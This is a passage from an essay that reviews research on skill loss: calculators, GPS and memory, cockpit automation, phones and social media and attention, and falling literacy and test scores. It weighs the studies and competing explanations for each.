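2. Do people need the skill to notice the failure?
3. Do other skills rest on it?
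4. Can people relearn it in time?

Archery comes out as a harmless loss. Guns do jam, but a soldier notices at once, and a bow would not help him much.

Being able to notice failures matters because some aren't obvious. A phone's owner can tell when the battery dies and ask a stranger for directions. But if the translator's AI drops a "not", the English still reads smoothly, and only someone who can compare it with the Portuguese will see the mistake. Unnoticed failures also delay recovery, since people have no reason to relearn a skill until they know they need it.

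A skill that supports other skills can matter even if the tool that replaces it never fails. A child who never learned the multiplication tables could get every product right with a calculator and still struggle to simplify a fraction in algebra, because she wouldn't see which numbers divide into which.

Whether people can relearn a skill in time depends on the skill and the emergency. A hiker can learn to read a map in an afternoon, but a surgeon can't learn to operate by hand while the patient is on the table. Sometimes only a few people need to keep the skill. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the training back in the 2010s, partly because it feared that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. The Navy could restart the training because it still had instructors and textbooks.

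So losing a skill does practical harm if the tool fails and people either don't notice or can't take over quickly enough. It also does harm if people need other skills that never develop without the lost one. These conditions don't cover every harm. Ferdman would say that a person's life can be poorer even if the tool is perfectly reliable, and Braverman's machinist was worse off even if the machine never broke down.

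### Calculators in school

A calculator almost never gives a wrong answer, but children sometimes press the wrong keys. A pupil who means to multiply 48 by 25 but types 4.8 gets 120, and needs some feel for numbers to suspect that the answer is too small. Later mathematics also builds on arithmetic, so there was reason to worry about children losing the skill. Angier recalls in *From soundbite to sound practice* that England's schools minister, Nick Gibb, warned in 2011 that children could become too dependent on calculators if they used them too young. The government later banned calculators from the national tests that children take at about eleven.

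The evidence on calculators is mostly reassuring. Ellington's (2000) meta-analysis, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, pooled the results of 53 studies. The most relevant to skill are those in which pupils learned with calculators and then took a test without them. Weaker pupils of all ages and average high-school pupils got better at working with pencil and paper. Average younger pupils and strong pupils of any age calculated about as well as they would have otherwise. Problem solving improved in all grades. Her 2003 version, with 54 studies, described the results on tests without calculators as mixed but again found no harm.

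An earlier meta-analysis of 79 studies, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986), did find that one group, average fourth-grade pupils (aged nine or ten), had weaker basic skills after sustained calculator use. That fits the advice in a later review for the EEF, an English education charity, that primary pupils should use calculators regularly but not every day. The review also recommends teaching pupils to estimate an answer before they calculate it, a skill they need to notice when they have pressed a wrong key. The education magazine Tes quotes the review as saying that pupils who learn to use calculators alongside mental methods are likely to use calculators less and to use them better.

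However, most of the studies Ellington pooled added calculators to traditional lessons. The children still learned arithmetic from a teacher, so the studies do not show what would have happened if calculators had replaced the practice. A pupil using a chatbot alone at home can skip the practice, although an AI tutor that gives hints might be closer to these lessons. Ellington also had too little data to tell whether the skills lasted or whether pupils could apply them to new kinds of problem.

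### Navigation and memory

The evidence on satellite navigation points the other way but is much weaker. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested how well 50 regular drivers found their way through virtual environments without GPS. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most on tasks that rely on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering places.

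The heavy users had not turned to GPS because they thought they had a poor sense of direction, so Dahmani and Bohbot think that GPS caused the decline. But people can misjudge their own sense of direction, and a sample of 13 is very small. Another factor, such as a change in where or how much a person drove, could also explain both the GPS use and the decline.

Even if GPS does weaken the skill, the harm to most drivers is small, because a dead phone is obvious and a wrong turn usually adds only a few minutes. A driver may not notice choosing the wrong one of two towns with the same name, but road signs normally reveal the mistake. Adults can also learn the skill. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire (2011) followed trainee London taxi drivers, who spend three or four years memorising the city's streets, and found growth in part of the hippocampus among those who qualified. An ordinary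 driver needs to know far less. People also use the hippocampus to remember events, and it would be more worrying if other kinds of memory suffered too, but tests in virtual mazes can't establish that.

The idea that search engines harm memory is more famous but no better supported. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011) had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another experiment, people who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google". Sparrow and her colleagues took this as a sign that the questions had made people think of searching.

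The Social Sciences Replication Project, which repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, failed in 2018 to reproduce the colour-naming result. Margondai and colleagues cite the original work only as history, because several attempts to replicate parts of it have failed. Schooler and Storm (2021) did reproduce the typing result, but only when people had reason to trust the computer to save their work.

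Even that result isn't deskilling. Someone who writes a shopping list can still memorise one, and people in the typing experiment remembered more when they expected to have no copy. Knowing very few facts would be a different problem for a population, because people use what they know to judge what they read. A reader with no idea how many people live in France won't notice a population figure that is ten times too high.

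Older people who use everyday digital technology tend to do better cognitively than those who don't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it wore down people's minds in general. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 adults, with an average age of about 69, and found that the odds of cognitive impairment were 58% lower among people who used digital technology. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, roughly 10 in every 100 users would be. In studies that followed people over several years, users also declined more slowly.

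Selection probably explains part of this. A man whose memory is starting to fail may give up on a new phone because it confuses him, in which case the impairment caused the lack of use. People who use technology also tend to be richer, healthier and better educated. The link remained when researchers adjusted for such differences, but they can't adjust fully for a mild decline that nobody has diagnosed. The findings are a good reason to doubt that digital devices cause "digital dementia" in older adults. They provide little evidence about never-skilling in children, because most of the people studied had learned to read, do arithmetic and find their way long before they owned a smartphone. They also provide little evidence about chatbots, which few of these people could have used.

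### Automation in the cockpit

"Ironies of Automation" (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) describes a problem in both industrial control rooms and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. The operator therefore gets little practice on ordinary days but has to take over in unusual conditions. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice he gets, so the best systems may require the most training. Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of her time had learned to run their plants by hand before automation, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

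Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested which skills airline pilots had retained. They had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, and asked them during the flights what they were thinking about. The pilots mostly still read the instruments and handled the controls well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Performance on these mental tasks was related to how often the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was on.

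The experimenters had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so they could not show that the pilots had once been better. But the tasks the pilots struggled with most included ones a pilot needs to notice that something is wrong.

People may have very little time to notice that they have lost a skill. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

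Pilots can't relearn a skill in five minutes, so aviation authorities make them practise beforehand. US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. After a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people, Congress demanded better training. A 2013 rule added simulator training in which pilots fly by hand at low speed and with unreliable speed readings, and recover from stalls. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The Federal Aviation Administration also encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often on normal flights.

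Casner's results suggest that pilots need to practise working out where they are, as well as handling the controls. A pilot who steers by hand while a moving map shows her position is practising only the skill that pilots seem to keep anyway.

Aviation can correct a loss of skill because airlines test their pilots regularly, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can ground pilots. Endoscopists who look for polyps with AI face fewer such checks, and the Portuguese translator faces none.

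## What social media has done to attention

Premise 1 includes the claim that social media has weakened people's attention. "Attention" can mean the ability to concentrate for as long as a task takes, which psychologists call sustained attention and measure with laboratory tests. It can also mean how often someone switches between tasks out of habit, or how willing someone is to do long or dull work when something more entertaining is available.

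The ability to concentrate, the habit of checking a phone, and the willingness to read something long can change separately. A man who checks his phone every few minutes at his desk may still concentrate through a three-hour exam. A student with excellent concentration may give up on a long novel because she would rather watch videos. Losing the ability would be the most serious change, because a person can at least try to break a habit by leaving the phone in another room.

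### Switching and boredom

The best-known figures on switching come from Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine. In 2004 she and her colleagues followed office workers with stopwatches and found that they looked at one screen for about two and a half minutes before turning to another. Later studies, which used software to record the switches, found an average of 75 seconds in 2012 and about 47 seconds from around 2016 onwards, with half of all stretches lasting 40 seconds or less. That median is probably the source of the 40-second figure that Harris cites.

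Mark measured people's switching habits only roughly. If the Portuguese translator moves between the original text, her draft and a dictionary, the software records a switch every few seconds, even though she may be concentrating on one sentence. The samples were also small and consisted of office workers, whose work had changed since 2004. Email and chat programs give them reasons to switch that are unrelated to social media.

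Frequent switching can do harm even if people's ability to pay attention is unchanged. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* describes an experiment in which interruptions of only 2.8 seconds broke people's concentration and caused more errors in a task with a fixed sequence of steps.

Researchers have studied people's willingness to pay attention much less. Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht (2024) ran seven experiments with 1,223 people on skipping between and within videos. People expected skipping to relieve boredom, but students who could skip ended up more bored than when they watched one video all the way through. The results were less clear with online articles and with people who were not students. If the effect is real, a habit of skipping could make people less willing to stick with anything slow. But the experiments measured boredom over minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect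 builds up over years.

### Short videos

*Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters et al., 2025) is a meta-analysis of 71 studies of short-form video with 98,299 participants. Many people shared it in late 2025 as proof that TikTok was ruining concentration. People who were more engaged with short videos did worse on attention (r = −0.38) and on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (r = −0.41). Squaring the correlation of −0.38 shows that engagement and attention share about 14% of their variation.

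Most of those 71 studies were about mental health. In *Study*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown (2025) points out that the results on cognition come from only 14 studies, all done in China. The correlation also depended on how the researchers defined engagement. Overall cognition had a correlation of −0.55 with emotional attachment to the apps and −0.37 with addiction, but only −0.20 with time spent watching.

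Brown argues that if the videos damaged cognition, the hours spent watching should matter most, and that people with poor self-control may be more likely to become addicted. Such reverse causation is a serious problem for these studies because most of them measured everything at one time. Addiction scales make the problem worse because they include questions about whether a person can stop watching. Those questions partly measure self-control, so some correlation with inhibitory control is almost guaranteed.

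The weak correlation with hours is less informative than Brown suggests. Most studies asked people how much they watched, and *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes self-reported phone time as notoriously unreliable. Random errors in these reports would make a real correlation look weaker. Hours may also be the wrong measure if the harm depends on how often a person swipes.

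Publication bias could push the figures the other way. Researchers are more likely to write up a study that found a link, and journals are more likely to accept it. If several teams found no link and did not publish, the average of the 14 studies is too high.

An experiment would help to show whether short videos weaken attention or people with weaker attention watch more of them. Nguyen and colleagues mention a team that ran both a survey and a longer experiment. In the survey, people who watched more short videos had poorer sustained attention, but in the experiment, watching them made no significant difference.

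### Blocking the internet on phones

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 467 American and Canadian iPhone users agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group started immediately and the other started two weeks later.

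Participants took a five-minute test of sustained attention at the start, after two weeks and after four. The test shows a series of photographs, of which 90% are of cities and the rest are of mountains. Participants have to press a key for each city and do nothing for each mountain. Pressing soon becomes automatic, so people whose minds wander tend to press for a mountain.

The first group's average accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 during the block. The waiting group's went from 2.85 to 2.81, a change too small to distinguish from chance, then rose to 3.00 when that group blocked the internet. Across both groups the effect size was 0.23, so the average gain was a little under a quarter of the standard deviation of people's gains. Castelo and colleagues compare this to reversing ten years of ageing, or to a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and those with ADHD, but only 58.5%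 of people improved, and about half would do so if their scores moved at random.

Because a lottery decided who went first, reverse causation can't explain the result, but other things might. The participants knew what the study was about and may have tried harder after two weeks of giving something up. Expectations also seem to have affected how they rated their own attention, because the waiting group reported fewer lapses after the first two weeks, before it had blocked anything. Its score on the objective test did not improve in that period, so the test seems less vulnerable to expectations.

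Many people also dropped out. The main analysis of the attention test covers 244 people, and those who finished the study had better attention at the start than those who left. The block removed email, news and maps as well as social media, so the trial can't show which of them was responsible.

The trial is still the best evidence that phones reduce the ability to sustain attention, at least over five minutes. It also suggests that the reduction is small and that people can recover quickly, since a lasting loss would probably not improve in two weeks. The first group's attention score stayed about the same after the internet came back, though its members were still using their phones less than before the trial.

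### Phones that nobody is using

*Brain Drain* (Ward, Duke and colleagues, 2017) claims that a phone can reduce people's ability to think even when they ignore it. Participants left their phones on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room, and then took mental tests. The farther away the phone was, the better they did. Ward, who also worked on the trial of blocked phones, thinks that ignoring one's phone takes mental effort.

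The claim was about working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time, and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Ward and colleagues reported the effect even in people who successfully sustained their attention, so it was not evidence that phones shorten attention spans.

The finding has not held up well when repeated. In *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect*, Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022) publicly registered their plan, repeated the second experiment with the same tasks, and found that the phone's location made no difference. FORRT's *Brain Drain*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists two failed replications, but they appear to be an early version and the published version of this same study. Young (2021), in *Revisiting the “brain drain” effect*, reports that a team at the University of Bern also found no effect when it repeated part of the work.

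Meta-analyses of the question disagree:

- Hartanto, Lua and colleagues, in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, combined 33 studies of 4,368 people and found an effect of −0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, ran separate analyses for different mental functions and found an effect only on working memory. It was smaller than the theory predicted.
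- Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, found a significant negative effect in 22 studies, but they combined studies of phones that people were using with studies of phones that were only present.

Few people doubt that using a phone distracts from other work, so Böttger and colleagues' result is compatible with the other two. Parry also warns that most of the experiments were too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Small experiments make publication bias worse, because their results vary a lot by chance and the striking ones are more likely to be published. An idle phone on the desk may slightly affect memory, but there is little reason to think the effect matters much.

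### Concentration tests since 1990

None of this shows whether people concentrate worse than they used to. To find that out, researchers need to give the same test to different generations, and psychologists have used one called the d2 since 1962. The page has lines of the letters d and p with small dashes above and below them. The person has 20 seconds per line to cross out every d with exactly two dashes. The 14 lines take almost five minutes of dull, careful work.

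*Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2023) collects d2 attention test results from 21,291 people in 287 groups, tested between 1990 and 2021. The Flynn effect is the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. The concentration score is the number of letters marked correctly minus the number marked wrongly. Adults' scores rose over the period, and children's showed no clear change.

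The evidence for the rise is not very strong. The year of testing explained only about 5% of the variation between adult groups. The trend disappeared when Andrzejewski and colleagues used a method that gives less weight to unusual groups, or when they looked only at German-speaking countries. The groups were volunteers and students from many places, so a change in who took the test could look like a change in ability.

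Children made more errors in later years, and Andrzejewski and colleagues suggest that they had become more impulsive. Greater impulsivity would fit the worry about phones, but the evidence comes from only about 33 groups, and errors fell in German-speaking countries. The researchers also suggest reasons unrelated to phones. The test instructions may stress speed, and children may believe that working fast shows ability or see no reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count.

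Publication bias is less of a problem here than in the research on short videos. Most researchers used the d2 attention test for some other purpose, such as checking that two groups were comparable, so they had no reason to leave a study unpublished because the average score was low or high. The participants also took a test instead of describing their own attention.

Given these results, adults' ability to concentrate for five minutes probably had not collapsed by 2021. By then smartphones had been common for a decade in most of the countries involved, but TikTok had been widely available for only about three years. A person who can cross out letters for five minutes may also still struggle to read for an hour.

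### Following teenagers over time

If social media harms attention, the damage might appear first in children, who use it for years while their self-control is still developing. *Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control in Youths* (Telzer and Burnell, 2026) used screen-time records from the iPhones of 79 Americans aged 11 to 18 instead of unreliable estimates. On average, participants spent 2.22 hours of the seven-hour school day on their phones, and the older ones checked them 64 times. Those who checked more often did worse on a test of holding back a response, but that comparison included only about 30 teenagers, measured at one point in time. The link may exist because impulsive teenagers check their phones more.

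Following the same children for years helps with this problem, because researchers can see whether social media use or inattention came first. The largest such study in the United States, the ABCD study, began with children aged nine and ten. Samson Nivins, Torkel Klingberg and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of data on 8,324 of them. Those who used social media more became slightly more inattentive over time, according to their parents, while television and video games had no such association. Children who were already inattentive did not later increase their social media use, which is evidence against inattention causing the use.

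The effect on each child was small, and something else could have caused both changes. If parents become less strict when their child is 11, the child may spend more time on Instagram and also stop finishing homework. A parent annoyed to see a daughter on her phone all evening may also be quicker to call her inattentive, whether or not her ability to pay attention has changed.

Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) used the same study to compare the mental test scores of 6,554 children, grouped by how their social media use changed between the ages of about nine and thirteen. Compared with children who used almost none, those whose use rose to about an hour a day scored one or two points lower on some tests of reading, vocabulary and memory, where average scores are around 100. Those whose use rose to three hours or more, about 6% of the sample, scored up to four or five points lower. Test scores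 are a separate outcome from attention, and because both teams studied the same children, their results do not independently confirm each other.

In a smaller Dutch study, Maartje Boer and colleagues (2020) followed 543 teenagers and found that problems with social media, such as being unable to cut down, predicted more ADHD symptoms later, but heavy use without such problems did not. Like the meta-analysis of short videos, this suggests that compulsive use matters more than time spent. It also suggests that compulsive use may partly cause these symptoms, not just reflect poor self-control.

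### The dispute between Haidt and his critics

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt is the most prominent defender of the view that phones have harmed a generation. His book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) lists fragmented attention among the main harms, along with lost sleep, less time with friends and addiction. Brown reports that Haidt responded to the short-video findings by writing of "the global destruction of the human ability to pay attention".

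Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book for *Nature*, replied that most of the evidence is correlational, that the associations are small and mixed, and that young people who already have problems may use social media more. She and Haidt argue mostly about depression and anxiety, but her objections also apply to attention. One of her own studies gives Haidt some support on attention. She, Madeleine George and others (2018) surveyed 151 teenagers at risk of mental health problems several times a day for a month. The teenagers reported more symptoms of ADHD on days when they used digital technology more. Heavier use also predicted worse self-control 18 months later.

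Haidt's best reply is that comparing heavy and light users can miss harm to a whole group. A pupil without a phone still sits in a class of distracted pupils, so she may do nearly as badly as they do, and the comparison will show little difference. This is a good reason not to dismiss small correlations, but a harm to everyone should show up in population scores, and adults' scores on the d2 did not fall. On present evidence, "destruction" is far too strong. However, Odgers's point about reverse causation doesn't explain the results of the trial that blocked phones.

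### Phone bans and age limits

Haidt's argument about groups also makes school bans a useful test, because a ban takes phones from everyone at once. Most researchers have measured grades or behaviour, which are only indirect evidence about attention.

Alp Sungu, Pradeep Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen (2025) ran the largest randomised trial of classroom phone bans, with nearly 17,000 students at colleges in India. Students in some classes had to hand in their phones before the lesson. Those students' grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, and weaker students gained more.

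David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) studied a large school district in Florida after the state restricted phones in class. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially for Black students, as schools enforced the rule. Test scores improved by around one percentile in the second year. Unexcused absences also fell, so much of the gain may have come from students being in school more often rather than concentrating better.

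In England, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 schools and found no difference in attainment, classroom behaviour or wellbeing between schools that restricted phones and schools that allowed them. Pupils at the stricter schools used their phones less during the day, but their total use was about the same, so they may have used them more at home. The schools had chosen their own policies, though, and a school with bad behaviour may be more likely to ban phones, which would hide a benefit.

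The Dutch government introduced national guidelines against phones in class in 2024 and later asked schools about concentration. About three quarters of the secondary schools surveyed said that pupils concentrated better, but only around a third reported better results. Teachers see pupils every day and would notice if they stopped looking at their phones. But schools that have worked to enforce a ban may want to believe that it succeeded. They also probably noticed a change in habits, since pupils who can't reach their phones will switch to them less often whether or not their ability to concentrate has changed.

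In December 2025, Australia became the first country to require major social media platforms to keep out children under 16. By January 2026 the platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts, according to the Australian government. The removals show that the companies acted on the law, but not how much less time children spend on social media, since a teenager can have several accounts or open a new one with a false age. They also don't show whether children concentrate any better.

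### How far this supports premise 1

The evidence on attention supports a weak version of premise 1. Office workers switch between screens more often than they did twenty years ago, and having the internet on a phone probably makes people slightly worse at sustaining attention. Social media is probably responsible for some of this, but no study has separated its effect from those of email, messages and news. The stronger version of the argument depends on a general loss of the ability to concentrate, which the evidence does not support. The effect on children is the most uncertain, because the studies that followed them found small declines and the years of heaviest short-video use are recent.

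The trial of blocked phones also raises a concern about premise 4. It seems people could produce the same effect on attention themselves with a free setting on their phones. Yet only about a quarter of those who agreed to the block kept to it, even though 83% of the participants had said they were motivated to use their phones less.

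## What trends in literacy and test scores show

Premise 1 also includes the claim that people have become less skilled. Researchers can check this for reading and mathematics, because governments have tested the unassisted performance of large samples of adults and children for decades. Scores have fallen in many rich countries since the early 2010s, most of all in reading, but researchers don't agree on why.

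### Adult literacy

PIAAC, a survey run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tests the literacy and numeracy of people aged 16 to 65. Adults at literacy Level 1 or below can at best find clearly marked information in a short text. The National Center for Education Statistics reports in *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) that the share of American adults at Level 1 or below rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The share at Level 3 or above changed less, falling from 48% to 44%.

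Other countries had mixed results. The OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares 27 countries and economies that took part in both rounds of the survey, in most cases 11 years apart. Literacy scores rose by 15 points in Finland and 9 in Denmark, showed no clear change in 14 places and fell in 11. They fell by 23 points in South Korea and 21 in New Zealand. Numeracy results were more even, with scores rising in eight places and falling in seven.

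The survey also changed. About a quarter of people took the first round on paper, while everyone used a tablet in 2023, and the new test included more digital texts. The OECD repeated many of the old questions to keep the scores comparable, but the American scores may still not be fully comparable. The share of poor readers stayed near 18% from 2012 to 2017, then jumped in 2023 with the new test. A much smaller share of invited Americans also agreed to take part that year, and statisticians can't fully correct for that. The decline is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

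### Schoolchildren

The OECD's test of 15-year-olds, PISA, shows a clearer fall. About 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took it in 2025. The average reading score fell from a peak of 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Teen reading slumps to worst this century*. According to the OECD, scores in member countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics between 2015 and 2025, but only modestly in science. A 15-year-old typically gains about 20 points a year, though this varies a lot between countries.

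The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives each country's trend since 2015 in points per decade. Reading scores fell by 60 points or more in Iceland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Norway. They fell by about 7 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and rose by 34 in Turkey and 14 in Taiwan.

Finnish 15-year-olds' PISA reading scores fell by 55 points per decade, yet Finns aged 16 to 24 did better on the adult survey in 2023 than the same age group had in 2012. Norway's results show the same contrast. Some of the PISA decline came too late to affect those young adults, but many of them belonged to year groups whose school scores were already falling. They may have caught up after 15, or they may have tried harder on the adult survey because an interviewer was present. Either way, a poor PISA result does not prove that a generation will read poorly as adults.

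American children did worse on their national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), than the small PISA decline would suggest. NAEP scores rose from 1990 until about 2013 and then began to fall. By 2024, eighth-graders' reading scores were at their lowest since the early 1990s. The American Enterprise Institute's *Testing Theories of Why* (2025) reports that the decline was overwhelmingly among the bottom half of students, while stronger students often held steady. A separate version of NAEP has used similar questions, on paper, for half a century. American Experiment's *New test results show growth for 9 year olds* notes that scores on that version peaked in 2012 for both nine- and 13-year-olds. A change in test format is therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

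Dewey, Fahle, Kane, Reardon and Staiger call the period since 2013 a "learning recession" in *From Learning Recession to Learning Recovery* (2026), the latest Education Scorecard report. They put state test results from about 35 million pupils on a common scale to compare school districts. Pupils lost as much per year in reading from 2017 to 2019 as from 2019 to 2022, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds "U-Shaped Recovery"* (2026).

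The decline followed large gains. In Turner's *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026), Reardon says that the average fourth-grader in 2013 could do mathematics at the level of a sixth-grader in 1990. No state has returned to its 2013 level, but children today may still know more mathematics than their parents did at the same age.

### IQ scores and the comparison of brothers

IQ scores rose by roughly three points per decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Researchers have found that scores in several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland, have stopped rising or fallen since the 1990s.

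One explanation is that the population changed. If parents with lower scores had more children, or if more immigrants took the test in an unfamiliar language, the average would fall even if no family did worse than before. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) tested this idea using the military ability-test scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then declined.

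Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers and found that the gaps between their scores reproduced the whole national pattern, both the rise and the fall. Suppose a couple had one son in 1976 and another in 1986. Both sons have parents with the same genes and the same country of origin. If the national decline came only from changes in which families had children, the younger son should score about as well as the older one, apart from a small disadvantage that later-born children tend to have. Since the decline also appeared between brothers, something in the environment must have changed between one brother's childhood and the next.

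Schooling, media, nutrition and health could all differ between brothers born ten years apart, so comparing their scores doesn't show what caused the decline. Scores could also have fallen because schools stopped teaching some of what the test measures. But smartphones did not start the decline, because scores began falling among men who took the test in the early to mid-1990s. Even the youngest men took it by about 2010.

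In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) analysed a free online test that almost 400,000 people took between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning and completing patterns, but rose for mentally rotating shapes. The participants were volunteers, and the kind of person who found the website may have changed over the years. The mixed results also count against a general loss of intelligence.

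### Reading for pleasure

Americans have also been reading less for pleasure. Jessica Bone and colleagues (2025) analyzed the American Time Use Survey, which asks people to account for everything they did on one day. Among more than 236,000 people surveyed between 2003 and 2023, the share who read for pleasure that day fell from a peak of 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. Books, magazines, newspapers, e-books and audiobooks all counted. People who still read spent slightly longer on it than readers had before.

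This decline began before the iPhone went on sale in 2007, so phones did not start it, though they may have kept it going. It also shows only a change in habits. Someone who switches from a newspaper to the same articles on her phone may drop out of the figures without reading any less.

If people do read less, they also get less practice. In PISA 2018, students who read fiction and longer texts for school scored higher, even after the OECD adjusted for family background. That could be because long texts make people better readers, or because teachers give longer books to classes that can manage them. Students' enjoyment of reading fell between 2009 and 2018, and parents in many countries also became less likely to call reading their favourite hobby.

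### What the rival explanations predict

Five explanations for the fall in test scores make different predictions:

| Explanation | When scores should fall | Where they should fall | Whose scores, or which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones and social media | From about 2012, as use spread | All countries where use is heavy | Teenagers and adults more than young children |
| Weaker school accountability | After 2011 | United States | Pupils in weak schools, in the subjects the law tested |
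| Pandemic | From 2020 | Most where schools closed longest | Mainly schoolchildren |
| Migration or sampling | As the mix of people changes | Countries where the mix changed most | The average, but not people born in the country |
| Less effort on tests | As students stop caring | Tests with no consequences | All subjects, especially late in the test |

**Migration** explains little of the American decline. The psychologist Jean Twenge points out in Rogelberg's *Stop blaming immigration for low U.S. reading scores* (2026) that the foreign-born share of American children rose only from 3.37% in 2015 to 4.36% in 2024. Even if those children scored 100 points lower than everyone else, a one-percentage-point rise in their share would lower the average by only one point. Twenge's figure leaves out children born in America to immigrant parents, but the OECD also found that changes in the student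 population do not explain the overall fall in PISA scores.

The evidence on adults is similar. According to NCES, people born in the United States made up two-thirds of adults with low literacy in 2012 and 2014. The University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025) found that this mix stayed stable as the group grew from 18% to 27% of adults. If the two-thirds figure still held in 2023, US-born adults with low literacy rose from about 12% of all adults to 18%. In Germany, by contrast, literacy rose among people born in the country and fell among those born abroad, so migration probably hid an improvement.

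**Less effort** is harder to rule out. PISA doesn't affect anyone's grades, and in most countries students said they tried less hard in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The share of "hasty readers", who answered simple reading items quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. (A summary by the OECD gives 9%.)

However, the decline doesn't seem to be simply a result of students no longer trying. In *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles*, the OECD found that scores usually fell more among students who took the reading test in the first hour, when they were fresh, than among those who took it in the second. Students were also slightly less likely to tick the same box for every statement in a contradictory list, and ticking the same box throughout is a sign of not paying attention. Science scores held steady between 2022 and 2025, whereas a loss of effort would probably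 have lowered them too.

The reading tasks that students increasingly got wrong often had longer texts. Students may have become less able to understand long texts or less willing to finish them, and PISA can't separate the two explanations.

The pandemic fits the decline in mathematics scores much better than the decline in reading scores. PISA mathematics scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. American mathematics scores began to recover in 2022. But the mathematics scores of the weakest American eighth-graders were already falling before the pandemic. In *Puzzling Over Declining Academic Achievement*, Wyckoff extended these students' 2013–2019 trend to 2024 and predicted a fall of 5.6 points. Their scores actually fell 12.0 points, so the old trend could account for nearly half of the loss.

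Results from Sweden and Costa Rica suggest that school closures did not cause the fall in reading. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, yet its reading scores later dropped by about 21 points. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and had no significant change. The pandemic may still have done harm in other ways, such as by increasing absence. In the United States, 23% of pupils were chronically absent in 2024–25, compared with 15% before the pandemic, though the Scorecard estimates that restoring the earlier attendance would have improved the recovery by only a few hundredths of a school year.

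The **weaker accountability** explanation applies mainly to the United States. The No Child Left Behind law of 2002 penalized schools that repeatedly missed test-score targets, with penalties that included major restructuring. The government began exempting states in 2011, and 38 states were exempt in the 2012–13 school year. Congress replaced the law in 2015. Low-scoring pupils had made the biggest gains under the 2002 law, according to *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a 'Generation-Long Decline'*, so it makes sense that they would lose the most when the pressure eased. In Schwartz's *The U.S. Is in a 'Learning Recession.' Is NCLB's End to Blame?* (2026), Kane compares the change to "turning off the smoke alarm", but he adds that accountability's effect is harder to show when scores were falling than when they were rising.

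This explanation has several problems. The law seems to have raised mathematics scores more than reading scores, yet reading has declined more persistently. American scores in history and civics also fell, though the law did not penalise schools for poor results in those subjects. The explanation also can't account for why scores fell among Norwegian teenagers or American adults.

Smartphones and social media spread at roughly the same time as scores fell, and they can explain why the decline occurred in many countries and among adults as well as children. Martin West notes in *Student Test Scores Keep Falling. What's Really to Blame?* that phone ownership among Americans aged 13 to 17 rose from 73% in 2014–15 to 93%. Students who spend at least seven hours a day on social media score lower than those who spend one to three. But weaker students may spend more time online because they find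 school unrewarding.

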